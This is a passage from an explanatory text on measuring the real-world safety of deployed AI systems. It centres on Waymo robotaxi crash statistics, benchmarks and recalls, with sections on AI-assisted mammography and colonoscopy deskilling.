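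The figures in this example are invented, but they show why a developer can't calculate the safety of a supervised car from tests of the software alone. An hour-long simulator session can't show how much drivers' attention falls over months of use, because participants know that researchers are watching and haven't had time to grow complacent. A carmaker can measure that only in cars that people drive every day, for example with a camera that records where the driver is looking when the software makes a mistake.

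## Safety records of systems already in use

The record of a system in everyday use includes conditions that a trial can miss, such as tired users, unusual streets and sudden downpours. But the cases are not assigned at random, so researchers have to estimate what would have happened without the system. For robotaxis, they estimate how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same miles.

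### Building the comparison

The calculation itself is short:

expected human crashes = miles driven × human crash rate

reduction = 1 − (robotaxi crashes / expected human crashes)

Several times a year, Waymo publishes its own comparison of crash rates for its cars and human drivers, with files that let anyone repeat it. Understanding AI's *Human drivers are to blame for most serious Waymo collisions* explains why the human rate is hard to measure: Waymo's sensors record every collision its cars have, while human drivers often don't report theirs.

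Waymo takes its crash data from the reports that NHTSA requires under an order on automated vehicles. It counts crashes regardless of fault, but leaves out those in which its car was legally parked or wasn't touched, because police databases don't include such vehicles either. The second exclusion would leave out, for example, a crash in which a Waymo car stops for no good reason and two other cars collide while swerving around it. The same rule applies to human drivers, but it favours Waymo if automated cars cause more of these crashes than humans do.

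The crash rates for the fleet and for human drivers also need the same unit. In 2022, US police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, which is 1.9 crashes or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A fleet operator counts its own crashed vehicles, so the right comparison is 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Using 1.9 instead would make a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers seem over 70% worse.

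Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles through June 2026 in five areas: 92.1 million in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, 21.1 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta. Waymo had also opened to the public in Dallas and Houston by then or soon after, but its analysis doesn't cover those cities.

Crashes must be defined the same way for Waymo and human drivers. Waymo has to report minor scrapes that a human driver would leave unreported, so it compares only crashes with an injury, an airbag deployment, or a serious injury or death. To identify serious injuries and deaths, it requests the police report and counts the crash if an officer recorded an incapacitating or fatal injury, since the human figures use the same codes.

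Small choices of definition still change the count. Waymo's first version of the comparison left out injuries of unknown severity. According to its release notes (Waymo, 2025), the company began including them in October 2024, partly in response to outside readers who had examined the data. Only a handful of crashes changed category, but outsiders could not have raised such questions if Waymo had published only percentages.

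Waymo then corrects the human injury-crash rate for unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates that about 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police, so Waymo divides the reported rate by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. The estimate is national, and Waymo acknowledges that reporting may differ between cities. The company doesn't correct the human rates of crashes that deploy an airbag or cause serious injury.

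Finally, it matches the location. In research that CleanTechnica's *Waymo Gets Scientific* (2026) reprints, Waymo found that drivers on surface streets in Memphis were in fatal crashes 8.4 times as often as those in Boston. Rates also vary within a city, and robotaxis spend much of their time in busy central areas. Waymo therefore divides each city into cells of about half a square mile and weights the human crash rate in each cell by its own share of driving there:

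human benchmark = Σ (share of Waymo's miles in cell i × human crash rate in cell i)

When Waymo introduced this adjustment in 2024, the human benchmark rose by 18% for airbag crashes and 29% for injury crashes. The adjustment is reasonable, but it makes Waymo look better, so it is worth checking how much the result depends on it.

### Waymo's record to June 2026

Waymo publishes the percentage reductions and the number of crashes avoided, which together imply these counts:

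| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | about 183 | about 1,024 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | about 80 | about 437 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | about 3 | about 58 | 95% |

The last result comes from only three serious crashes, so chance could have changed it noticeably. The 95% interval runs from the lowest to the highest true average that could plausibly have produced three crashes. A true average of 0.62 would give a 2.5% chance of three or more crashes, and an average of 8.77 would give a 2.5% chance of three or fewer. Dividing both averages by 58 gives 1.1% and 15.1%, so the reduction is between about 85% and 99%. Uncertainty in the human rate hardly widens this interval, because that rate is based on billions of miles.

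The evidence from single cities is much weaker. Waymo reports 100% fewer serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two over the same distance. A fleet as safe as human drivers would have a 15% chance of having none. The record of zero in Los Angeles is stronger evidence that Waymo's fleet is safer, because human drivers would have had about ten such crashes there.

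The count of serious-injury crashes may also be too low, because Waymo marks a crash as "unknown" for serious injury if it can't get a police report before publication. If three of the unknown crashes turned out to be serious, the figure would fall from 95% to 90%.

Earlier editions reported 92% fewer serious-injury crashes at about 170 million miles and 94% fewer at more than 220 million. At the current human benchmark, a total of three crashes would give roughly both percentages. The rise from 92% to 95% therefore probably reflects 100 million further miles with no additional serious-injury crash recorded, a distance over which human drivers would have had about 21. This result reflects either excellent performance or, in part, delayed police reports, and later editions should show which.

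The injury result rests on many more crashes but also on more adjustments. Removing them one at a time tests how much they matter:

| Human benchmark used | Expected injury crashes | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| As Waymo publishes it | 1,024 | 82% |
| Without the correction for unreported crashes | about 696 | 74% |
| Also without the location adjustment (at its 2024 size) | about 540 | 66% |

There are good reasons for both adjustments, so the true reduction is probably closer to 82% than to 66%. But in its September 2026 announcement, Waymo called the data "unequivocal" and said that at least 841 people had avoided injury. That number is too precise, since it would be about 513 without the correction for unreported crashes. It is still hard to dispute that Waymo's cars had far fewer injury crashes than the average driver, because the human benchmark would have to be more than five times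 too high for the difference to disappear.

The airbag result is a useful check because it needs no correction for unreported crashes. It also addresses the objection that robotaxis have fewer people aboard to hurt because they often travel empty. An airbag deploys whether or not anyone is in the seat, and the reduction is the same 82%.

Waymo's newer cars seem to explain little of its safety advantage over human drivers. In a 25-million-mile insurance study with the reinsurer Swiss Re, which Waymo cites, its bodily injury claims were 92% lower than those for all vehicles and 90% lower than those for vehicles from model years 2018 to 2021. But nobody records how many miles drunk or distracted people drive, so researchers can't exclude those drivers from the human rate to see whether Waymo meets Britain's "careful and competent" standard.

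### Where the reduction is smaller

Waymo's advantage is very uneven across types of crash. These figures are for crashes with any injury:

| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles meeting at an intersection | 15 | 404 | 96% |
| One vehicle, no one else | 2 | 72 | 97% |
| Pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% |
| Cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% |
| Motorcycle | 8 | 43 | 82% |
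| Secondary crash | 23 | 55 | 59% |
| Front-to-rear | 88 | 169 | 48% |

Front-to-rear crashes make up nearly half of the injury crashes that Waymo's cars still have. The reduction in front-to-rear crashes with an airbag deployment is only 41%. Waymo's cars had 9 head-on crashes with an airbag deployment against an expected 13, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Waymo doesn't publish who was at fault in its crashes. For Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, a reporter read the federal reports, filed between August 2025 and March 2026, on 78 driverless Waymo crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag. Many involved serious mistakes by other drivers. Waymo's own mistakes were nearly always excessive caution, and in one case a car stopped on a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge. Waymo wrote the crash descriptions itself, so they may favor the company,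 but the pattern is consistent with the crash counts. A car can do little about a driver who hits it from behind, but it can avoid stopping unexpectedly, so further improvement may have to come from making the cars more predictable to drivers behind them.

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study by Waymo's researchers, found large differences between crash types over 56.7 million miles. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than the human benchmark, with an interval from 87% to 99%. It was not significantly worse than human drivers for any type of crash, though for rare types that may only mean there were too few crashes to tell.

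### The insurers' estimate

IIHS, the insurers' research body, started from the same federal reports but filtered them differently. Its researchers removed hundreds of duplicates, along with cases in which the automation was off, the car was not on a public road or no real crash had happened. That left 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024, involving several companies. They then judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They counted crashes in which an airbag deployed as meeting this test, but not those after which someone complained of pain and left the scene.

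By that test, only 22% of the crashes were reportable, including 64 involving driverless Waymo cars. Human drivers would have had about 200 reportable crashes over roughly 50 million miles, which gives the reduction of 68%. The interval of about 59% to 75% accounts for chance but not for uncertainty in the researchers' judgement of which crashes were reportable. If they had counted 20 more of Waymo's minor crashes as reportable, the reduction would have been 58%.

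At first sight this conflicts with Waymo's 82%, but the two figures measure different things. Waymo's covers crashes with injuries, while IIHS's main figure includes crashes that only damaged property. For injury crashes alone, IIHS found a reduction of 81%. Comparing the main figures city by city shows where they part:

| City | Injury crashes, Waymo's analysis to June 2026 | Police-reportable crashes, IIHS, 2021–2024 |
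|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 71% fewer | 76% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 65% fewer | 71% fewer |
| San Francisco | 90% fewer | 35% fewer |
| Austin | 84% fewer | 4% more |

San Francisco affects the comparison between Waymo and human drivers more than Austin does, because Waymo had barely started in Austin by the end of 2024. San Francisco accounts for 30% of Waymo's miles but 54% of the injury crashes expected if humans had driven those miles, because the human benchmark there is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 1.95 in Phoenix.

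Part of the reason may be that California police records leave out many crashes without injuries, according to Waymo's release notes. If the data include Waymo's minor crashes but not human drivers', Waymo looks worse than it is. But IIHS found a 71% reduction in Los Angeles, so statewide underreporting can't be the whole explanation. Police in the two cities may record minor crashes differently, or Waymo's cars may really have more small collisions on San Francisco's crowded streets. San Francisco's injury crash rate for human drivers may also be too high after Waymo's adjustments, but even if it were twice the true value, the overall reduction in injury crashes would still be about 76%.

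IIHS's work is a valuable outside check but not fully independent. It depends on Waymo's mileage and crash reports, and its lead author, Eric Teoh, had earlier helped Waymo's researchers write a checklist for such comparisons. The agreement between IIHS and Waymo on injuries is therefore stronger evidence for Waymo's methods than for the accuracy of the underlying data.

### Freeways, snow, deaths and new software

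Waymo's human benchmark excludes freeways, and the company says it concentrates on surface streets because it has few freeway miles. It is unclear whether Waymo's own mileage also excludes freeways. The published rates and totals are consistent only if Waymo divides by all 271.3 million rider-only miles. That total either leaves out freeway driving or includes some freeway miles, which are then compared with human driving on surface streets, where injury crashes are more common.

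The effect on the overall result would be small. If a tenth of the miles were on freeways and human drivers never had an injury crash there, the expected number of injury crashes would fall from 1,024 to 922, and the reduction from 82% to 80%. But if freeway driving is a small part of the total, a serious weakness on freeways could also fail to show up in the overall result. A regulator deciding whether to allow freeway trips needs separate data on freeway crashes and miles, and a freeway benchmark.

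None of the five areas gets much snow, so the record doesn't show how safely Waymo's cars would handle winter driving in Denver, where the company was preparing to start driverless trips in July 2026. The comparison also doesn't adjust for time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages. Crash rates are higher late at night, so this would make Waymo's record look worse by comparison if its cars do a larger share of their driving then than human drivers do.

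Deaths remain too rare for a firm estimate. Waymo includes them in the serious-injury group but doesn't report them separately because, it says, it hasn't driven far enough. A national death rate would also be a poor comparison for driving in five cities. Feng Guo, a statistician at Virginia Tech quoted in Autonomous Vehicle International, argues that a meaningful assessment has to account for region, type of road and time of day.

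The record also combines many versions of the software and more than one kind of car. About four-fifths of the miles date from after January 2025, so most were driven by recent versions. The reduction in injury crashes was 82% at about 170 million, 220 million and 271 million miles, which rules out a large recent deterioration. If the reduction over the last 50 million miles had been only 60%, the total would have fallen to about 78%. But a fault introduced in June, or one that affects only a new vehicle, could easily go unnoticed in the total. In July 2026 Waymo began testing its system in the Hyundai Ioniq 5 with a specialist aboard. The fleet's past record is relevant to that car but can't replace tests of how the system performs with the new car's brakes and sensor positions.

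Waymo also used to publish comparisons with human drivers for any crash with property damage. It stopped after NHTSA changed the reporting rules in June 2025. Companies must now report crashes that cause more than $1,000 in damage, but below that amount they report only some kinds of crash, such as those in which their car hit something. No data on human drivers follow the same rule. The new rule saves companies paperwork but removes an early sign of trouble.

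### Companies that publish no mileage

Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not the miles they drive, or whether those miles had a human driver. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety says that only Waymo voluntarily discloses its driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate driverless crash rates for other operators.

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, had 10 police-reportable crashes in the IIHS data. That count alone is no evidence that Zoox is either safe or dangerous, because its crash rate depends on how many miles it drove. At the human rate implied by the study, about 4 crashes per million miles, human drivers would have 10 crashes in 2.5 million miles. Zoox's rate would be two and a half times the human rate if it drove one million miles, but only a quarter of it if it drove ten million. Some of the crashes may also have happened with a trained driver aboard.

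Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, at first with an employee in the passenger seat. The IIHS study ends in 2024, so it does not cover the service. Tesla publishes mileage for the driver-assistance software in its customers' cars, but that software is Level 2, which requires a driver to supervise it, so the results reflect the driver's attention as well as the software. Waymo's record cannot substitute for Tesla's, because the two companies use different sensors, software and operating rules.

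A regulator could fix this cheaply by requiring companies to report their monthly mileage by area, road type and whether a human driver was aboard. Companies already have these numbers, and one that wants permission to expand has little excuse for withholding them. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said the current system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion".

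### Mammograms in ordinary practice

Diagnosis has no close equivalent to the problem of missing mileage, because hospitals usually know how many patients they have examined. The harder problem in diagnosis is that clinicians choose when to use the software, which can distort the results.

The largest study of this kind is PRAIM, from Germany's breast screening programme. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 463,094 women screened by 119 radiologists at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists read each mammogram, as is normal in Germany, and each could choose to open it in ordinary software or in a viewer with AI from the company Vara. The AI group consisted of the 260,739 women for whom at least one radiologist used the AI viewer.

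The viewer marked some examinations as probably normal. It also had a safety net that showed a warning and the suspicious area when a radiologist was about to clear an examination the AI had rated highly suspicious. The radiologist could then reconsider.

Because the radiologists chose when to use AI, the researchers adjusted for who read each examination and how the AI had classified it. They had classifications for the control group too, because the AI had processed those images without showing the readers its results. The researchers used both factors to estimate each examination's probability, e, of being read with AI. They then weighted each examination in the AI group by 1 − e and each one in the control group by e. If certain radiologists used AI for 90% of one kind of case, each of their AI readings of those cases counted for 0.1 and each of their ordinary readings for 0.9. This method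 gives the most influence to cases that were about equally likely to be read with or without AI.

After this adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6% (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They called back slightly fewer women with AI, 37.4 per 1,000 compared with 38.3, so a larger share of the women called back had cancer, 17.9% compared with 14.9%.

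Weighting can balance only the factors that the researchers recorded. If radiologists turned to the AI viewer when they had more time, or avoided it for women whose earlier images worried them, the comparison would still be unfair. The German increase lies well within the 95% interval from the randomised MASAI trial. This supports the German result but does not confirm it, because the two programmes used different software in different ways.

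PRAIM also had no results yet for interval cancers, so it left the same doubts about missed and harmless cancers that MASAI's later follow-up was designed to address. Several of its authors worked for Vara. PRAIM's great strength is that it took place at ordinary screening sites, where radiologists were free to ignore the software, as they would be in most hospitals. A health service with MASAI's evidence of benefit could reasonably treat PRAIM as evidence that the benefit holds outside a trial.

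### Whether clinicians lose the skill

Radiologists who use AI every day may also change in ways that records of AI-assisted results can't show. A Polish study looked for such a change in doctors who perform colonoscopies. In this examination, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark possible growths on the screen. A standard measure of a doctor's quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

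In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. After that, the examination date determined whether the doctor used AI. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after. The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

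The researchers suggest that the doctors had come to rely on the software and searched less carefully without it. This is plausible, but the study doesn't show it, because other things changed at the same time. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out that the centres' workload rose from 795 colonoscopies in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. Tired or hurried doctors might have found fewer adenomas regardless of the software they used. Critics also noted that three months is a short time for experienced specialists to lose a skill.

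The examinations with AI give some support to the critics. In the second period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the 28.4% they had found earlier without it. If the only change had been that doctors searched poorly when the software was off, they should have done at least as well with it on as they had before. The difference of 3 points could be chance, and reliance on the software might also have made doctors less careful while using it. But the later patients could equally have had fewer adenomas, or the whole service could have been under strain.

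A better study would randomly give some doctors the software for several months and then test all of them without it. Until someone does this, a hospital can measure the effect itself by scheduling some examinations without AI and tracking each doctor's detection rate. The hospital needs to know how well its doctors work without the software in case it fails or the hospital later withdraws it. If doctors have lost some of their skill, patients may for a time be worse off than if the hospital had never introduced the software.

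## Incidents, investigations and recalls

Crash rates count only harm that has already happened, so robotaxis can behave dangerously for months without affecting them. For example, a robotaxi that blocks an ambulance, or passes a stopped school bus while children are getting off, doesn't add to its company's crash rate if it hits nobody. Investigators can often find out why the car behaved as it did, and whether other cars with the same software would do the same, by studying one such incident closely.

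Reported incidents don't show how often a failure happens, because reports depend on who is watching. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), media reports prompted the agency to open its first investigation of Waymo and school buses on 17 October 2025. An Atlanta television station had broadcast a video of a Waymo car driving around a bus. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reported that NHTSA knew the fleet was driving two million miles a week and judged other incidents likely.

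By late January 2026, the school district in Austin, whose buses carry cameras, had documented 23 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing school buses, and Atlanta's schools had recorded nine (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). Waymo has driven roughly two and a half times as far in Austin as in Atlanta, so the counts are no evidence that its cars behave worse there. The counts also depend on cameras, and a city without them on its buses might have recorded no cases.

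Crash reports are also a poor basis for comparing companies. Waymo cars were involved in 536 of the 572 automated-vehicle crashes reported in California in 2026 up to 19 November, according to Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026). That figure mostly reflects the size of Waymo's fleet. Some reports arrive late. NHTSA told Tesla in *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) that it had found numerous crash reports filed several months or more after the crash. Tesla's recent record looked better than it was until those reports arrived.

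The details of a crash can matter more than the crash count. On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near her school in Santa Monica, California. She had minor injuries. Waymo said its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 before hitting her, and that by its model a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14. That comparison presumably starts both drivers at the same speed, but a careful driver might already have slowed down near a school at drop-off time. NHTSA is also examining how the cars are meant to behave in those conditions. A car that braked equally hard over the same distance from 15 mph would have stopped before reaching her, because such braking removes a fixed amount from the square of the speed, here 17² − 6² = 253, and 15² is only 225.

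### Construction zones on freeways

Waymo began offering the public driverless freeway rides in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. Jacobs reported in *Waymo expands robotaxi service to freeways across San Francisco, LA, and Phoenix* that early-access users got the rides first, on trips where the freeway was clearly faster. Freeways are simpler than city streets in some ways because they normally have no pedestrians or complicated junctions, but construction crews sometimes work on foot beside fast traffic.

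NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed, describes the first incidents. On 11 April 2026 a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a planned construction zone, and five more such entries followed on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learned about and responded to closures. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking off a closed lane. Waymo found that the software had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

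Passengers could do little when a Waymo car drove into a construction zone. Elliot Slade was in one that did so in May, and he said it sped up despite signs, lights and police in the distance (CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Police chased the car, which eventually left the freeway and pulled into a residential neighbourhood.

Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May. On 17 June it filed a recall with NHTSA covering 3,871 cars. A recall of driving software usually means a software update rather than a return to the workshop, and Waymo owned every car. The new software was better at recognising construction zones, gave them more priority over other hazards, and slowed the car when it might be inside one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help. It began to resume freeway driving on 25 June, and by 29 June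 every driverless car had the update.

The problem came back in the autumn. Waymo reported in later filings eight incidents involving closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, according to TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*. On 5 November three cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day a car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco briefly used the shoulder to try to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic. An officer swerved in front of the car to slow it down, according to Potter (2026) in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

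Waymo responded that day by narrowing the conditions in which its cars could drive on freeways. But on 9 November three more cars drove into work areas marked with cones, according to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*. Waymo tightened the limits again on 10 and 11 November.

On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways, calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered active construction zones. The order lasts until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. Waymo stopped commercial freeway rides in its other markets the same day, but kept testing on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

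On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls, each covering 4,488 cars. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and the other concerns police officers directing traffic by hand. Waymo was still working on the repair for the freeway problem (The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*), and the interim remedy was to keep the cars off freeways.

The June recall described the fault as entering freeway construction zones, but the traffic break on Interstate 280 didn't involve one. The system seems to have a broader weakness in recognising closed lanes, whether they are closed by cones, a work vehicle or a moving line of police cars. If engineers define a fault by known incidents, they may fix it in those situations but not in similar ones.

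Restricting where the cars drive is a sensible temporary repair, but it can fail too. A rule against driving in floods, for example, protects people only if the company or the car can tell which streets are flooded. After one of its cars drove into a flooded road in San Antonio, Waymo added weather-related limits and updated its maps. According to NHTSA, every affected car had these changes by 20 April 2026. In May, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets.

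### School buses

US drivers generally must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, and wait until the lights are off and the arm is retracted. In 2025, some Waymo cars stopped but then drove on too soon. In Austin, one car passed the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). It had already designed its cars to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior. As a result, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and moved off. Each feature was reasonable by itself, and testing them separately might not have revealed the problem.

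Waymo found the first known case through its own monitoring on 22 September. Its engineers identified the cause in October and sent out a correction between 5 and 17 November. All 3,067 affected cars had the new software by the time Waymo filed the recall on 10 December. Waymo had linked the fault to 12 police citations but no collisions, so an analyst looking only at crash rates would have missed it.

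But the cars kept passing school buses, and Austin's count rose from 19 in early December to 23 by 23 January. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, described one of the later incidents in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On the morning of 12 January, an empty Waymo car stopped for a bus in Austin and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered no, and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

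The November update was meant to correct what the software gave priority to, so it could hardly have prevented this incident. The Waymo car had correctly stopped, and it moved only after a remote worker gave it the wrong answer. Remote staff are part of a driverless service, so a company has to test them along with the software. Five human drivers also passed the bus during that stop, a reminder that the human standard here is not high. That doesn't excuse the Waymo car, because it had already stopped and only had to wait.

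Atlanta's count of nine violations begins in May 2025, three months before the release that Waymo blamed. Any violations that occurred before the release must have had another cause.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall fixed the problem, covering 2,895 Waymo cars. Most of the reported incidents had happened after Waymo said every car had the new software, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The update could still have reduced the number of incidents per month, because the faulty software was in wide use for only about two months, while the period after the repair was nearly a year.

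Waymo said it had received no citations since March 2026. This is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that time, and police do not cite every violation. The first known case, in September 2025, did not lead to a citation.

### Checking that a repair worked

Waymo released the school-bus software fix after what it called "successful validation" in its filing. A developer can replay the recorded incidents, confirm that the new software keeps the car stopped, and vary the bus's position and lights in simulation. These tests can establish that one fault is gone. To find out whether the cars have stopped passing school buses illegally, someone has to count every illegal pass after the repair, whatever caused it.

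Such a count need not take long. Waymo says its cars meet thousands of school buses a week. If the number is 3,000, the 12 citations linked to the fault, which came within about seven weeks, amount to roughly one for every 1,800 encounters. By the 3/n rule, 5,400 encounters without a citation would be good evidence that the rate had fallen, which would take less than two weeks. Evidence that it had fallen by at least 90% would take 54,000 such encounters, or 18 weeks. These figures treat the old rate as exact and assume that police are as likely to notice a violation after the repair as before.

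The repair is harder to check for freeway closures because the cars meet them less often and incidents come in clusters. The seven cars that entered closed lanes on 18 May had much the same software and may have met the same cones, so counting days with incidents is safer than counting cars. Waymo's filing describes incidents on three days in about six months of public service before the May restriction. The new incidents listed in the November filings began 14 weeks after the cars returned to freeways on 25 June. If the repair had done nothing and the amount of freeway driving had stayed the same, there would still have been about a 20% chance of no incidents in those 14 weeks.

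A summer without another incident was therefore weak evidence that the repair had worked. Waymo would have needed 26 weeks without one to be 95% confident that the rate had fallen, but it expanded its freeway service to Austin in September, before that much time could have passed. It could have learned more by sending cars with specialists aboard past many real closures, including layouts that engineers had not used to develop the repair. Testing only on the 13 incidents from April and May would have shown little about how the cars would respond to a police car blocking the lane.

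A company also has to check that the repair doesn't cause new problems. A car that slows down whenever it might be in a construction zone may brake for cones on the shoulder of an open freeway, and drivers behind may hit it. The follow-up should count these false alarms as well as missed closures.

### Emergency scenes

On 8 July 2026 Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, wrote to developers of driverless cars about what he called "a clear pattern" of interference with police, firefighters and ambulance crews. According to NHTSA (2026), cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances, and failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. Morrison called this a "functional insufficiency" and said that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases.'" Calling something an edge case, meaning an unusual situation at the limits of what a system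 was designed to handle, often implies that it can wait.

The letter names no company, as The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* pointed out, and gives no counts, so it doesn't show which cars are worst or how often this happens. But Morrison is right about edge cases, because a large fleet regularly meets emergency scenes even if an individual driver seldom does. Waymo provides over half a million trips a week, so if only one in 10,000 passed an emergency, that would still be over 50 a week. A failure at an emergency scene can also hurt someone who never appears in a crash report, such as a patient whose ambulance arrives five minutes late.

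The hand-signal recall shows how software can handle most of an encounter correctly and still fail. On 8 May 2026 a police officer directing traffic at a junction signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it stopped at the line. Crossing vehicles then hid the officer from the car's sensors. When the junction ahead looked clear, the car moved off without permission and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind the obstruction. A human driver would normally remember the officer's signal, but the software did not keep following it when the officer was out of sight. Waymo said it knew of no other collision from this fault. It completed the update on 6 November.

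NHTSA planned to discuss solutions with developers by the end of July, and it is working on longer-term requirements. In *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior*, Morrison says the agency wants to define "behavioral competencies" for automated vehicles, with tests to measure them. A test for emergency scenes would need to include many different scenes, because developers could otherwise tune their cars to a single arrangement of fire engine and flares.

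### Cruise and the Cybercab

Investigators often depend on the company for video and sensor data, so they need it to be candid. Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, was not candid about a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise's early report to NHTSA left out the dragging. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month, and in 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report. General Motors gave up the robotaxi business at the end of that year.

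A human driver started the crash, so a report that ended with the impact would have made the Cruise car look mostly unlucky. The omitted dragging showed that the software could not tell that a person was under the car, and that pulling over, normally a safe response to trouble, could make an injury much worse. Other Cruise cars had the same software, so regulators needed to know this immediately.

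By contrast, NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi without a steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, is about the car's safety certification rather than how it drives. Tesla put the first Cybercabs into service in Austin on 3 September 2026, and NHTSA opened an audit the next day (Los Angeles Times' *Tesla’s Cybercab launch triggers federal safety probe* (2026)). US carmakers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards. NHTSA wants to see the technical data behind Tesla's certification, and to know whether Tesla assumed that some of the standards don't apply to such a car. The audit covers about 1,000 vehicles, though only 45 were registered in Texas at the launch.

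Federal standards mostly cover equipment such as brakes and mirrors, so neither this investigation nor a valid certificate would be evidence of how well the Cybercab drives. Amazon's Zoox, whose robotaxis also lack a steering wheel, received an exemption in August that lets it charge for rides in Las Vegas.

### Safer overall but barred from freeways

California barred Waymo from freeways while the company was reporting 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Waymo says the recent encounters on Route 101 caused no collisions or injuries, and has described them as "largely isolated incidents". A spokesperson called the November recalls "standard steps" as the company moves to more complex roads (Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*). Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* supports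 part of Waymo's account, reporting that the company's crash rate per million miles was falling, based on the newspaper's own analysis of federal data.

The DMV is concerned more narrowly that Waymo's cars kept entering places where people were working, even after the company had restricted its freeway driving and made corrections.

Both positions can be true, because most of Waymo's safety record comes from surface streets. The fleet's crash rate could stay very low even if its cars were dangerous to construction workers. From 1 October to 9 November there were 11 closed-lane incidents, a rate of about 100 a year. If one in 50 led to a serious injury, there would be about two serious injuries a year. Human drivers would have had about 21 serious-injury crashes over Waymo's latest 100 million miles. If Waymo's cars had seriously injured two workers over that distance and had no other serious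 crashes, their serious-injury crash rate would still be about 90% lower than that of human drivers.

The absence of collisions so far is only modest reassurance. Waymo's filings describe 24 freeway incidents since April. If each had a 12% chance of causing a collision, there would be about a 5% chance of having none. Several cars sometimes entered on the same day, perhaps at the same site, so the incidents provide less evidence than 24 independent tests would.

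The best argument against the ban is that human drivers also enter closed lanes and crash into work crews. If they do so more often per mile than Waymo's cars, the ban could make construction workers less safe by putting more human drivers on the freeway. The DMV's public statement does not include a comparison of the two rates. The ban may also send Waymo's cars on longer trips along surface streets, where injury crashes are more common per mile.

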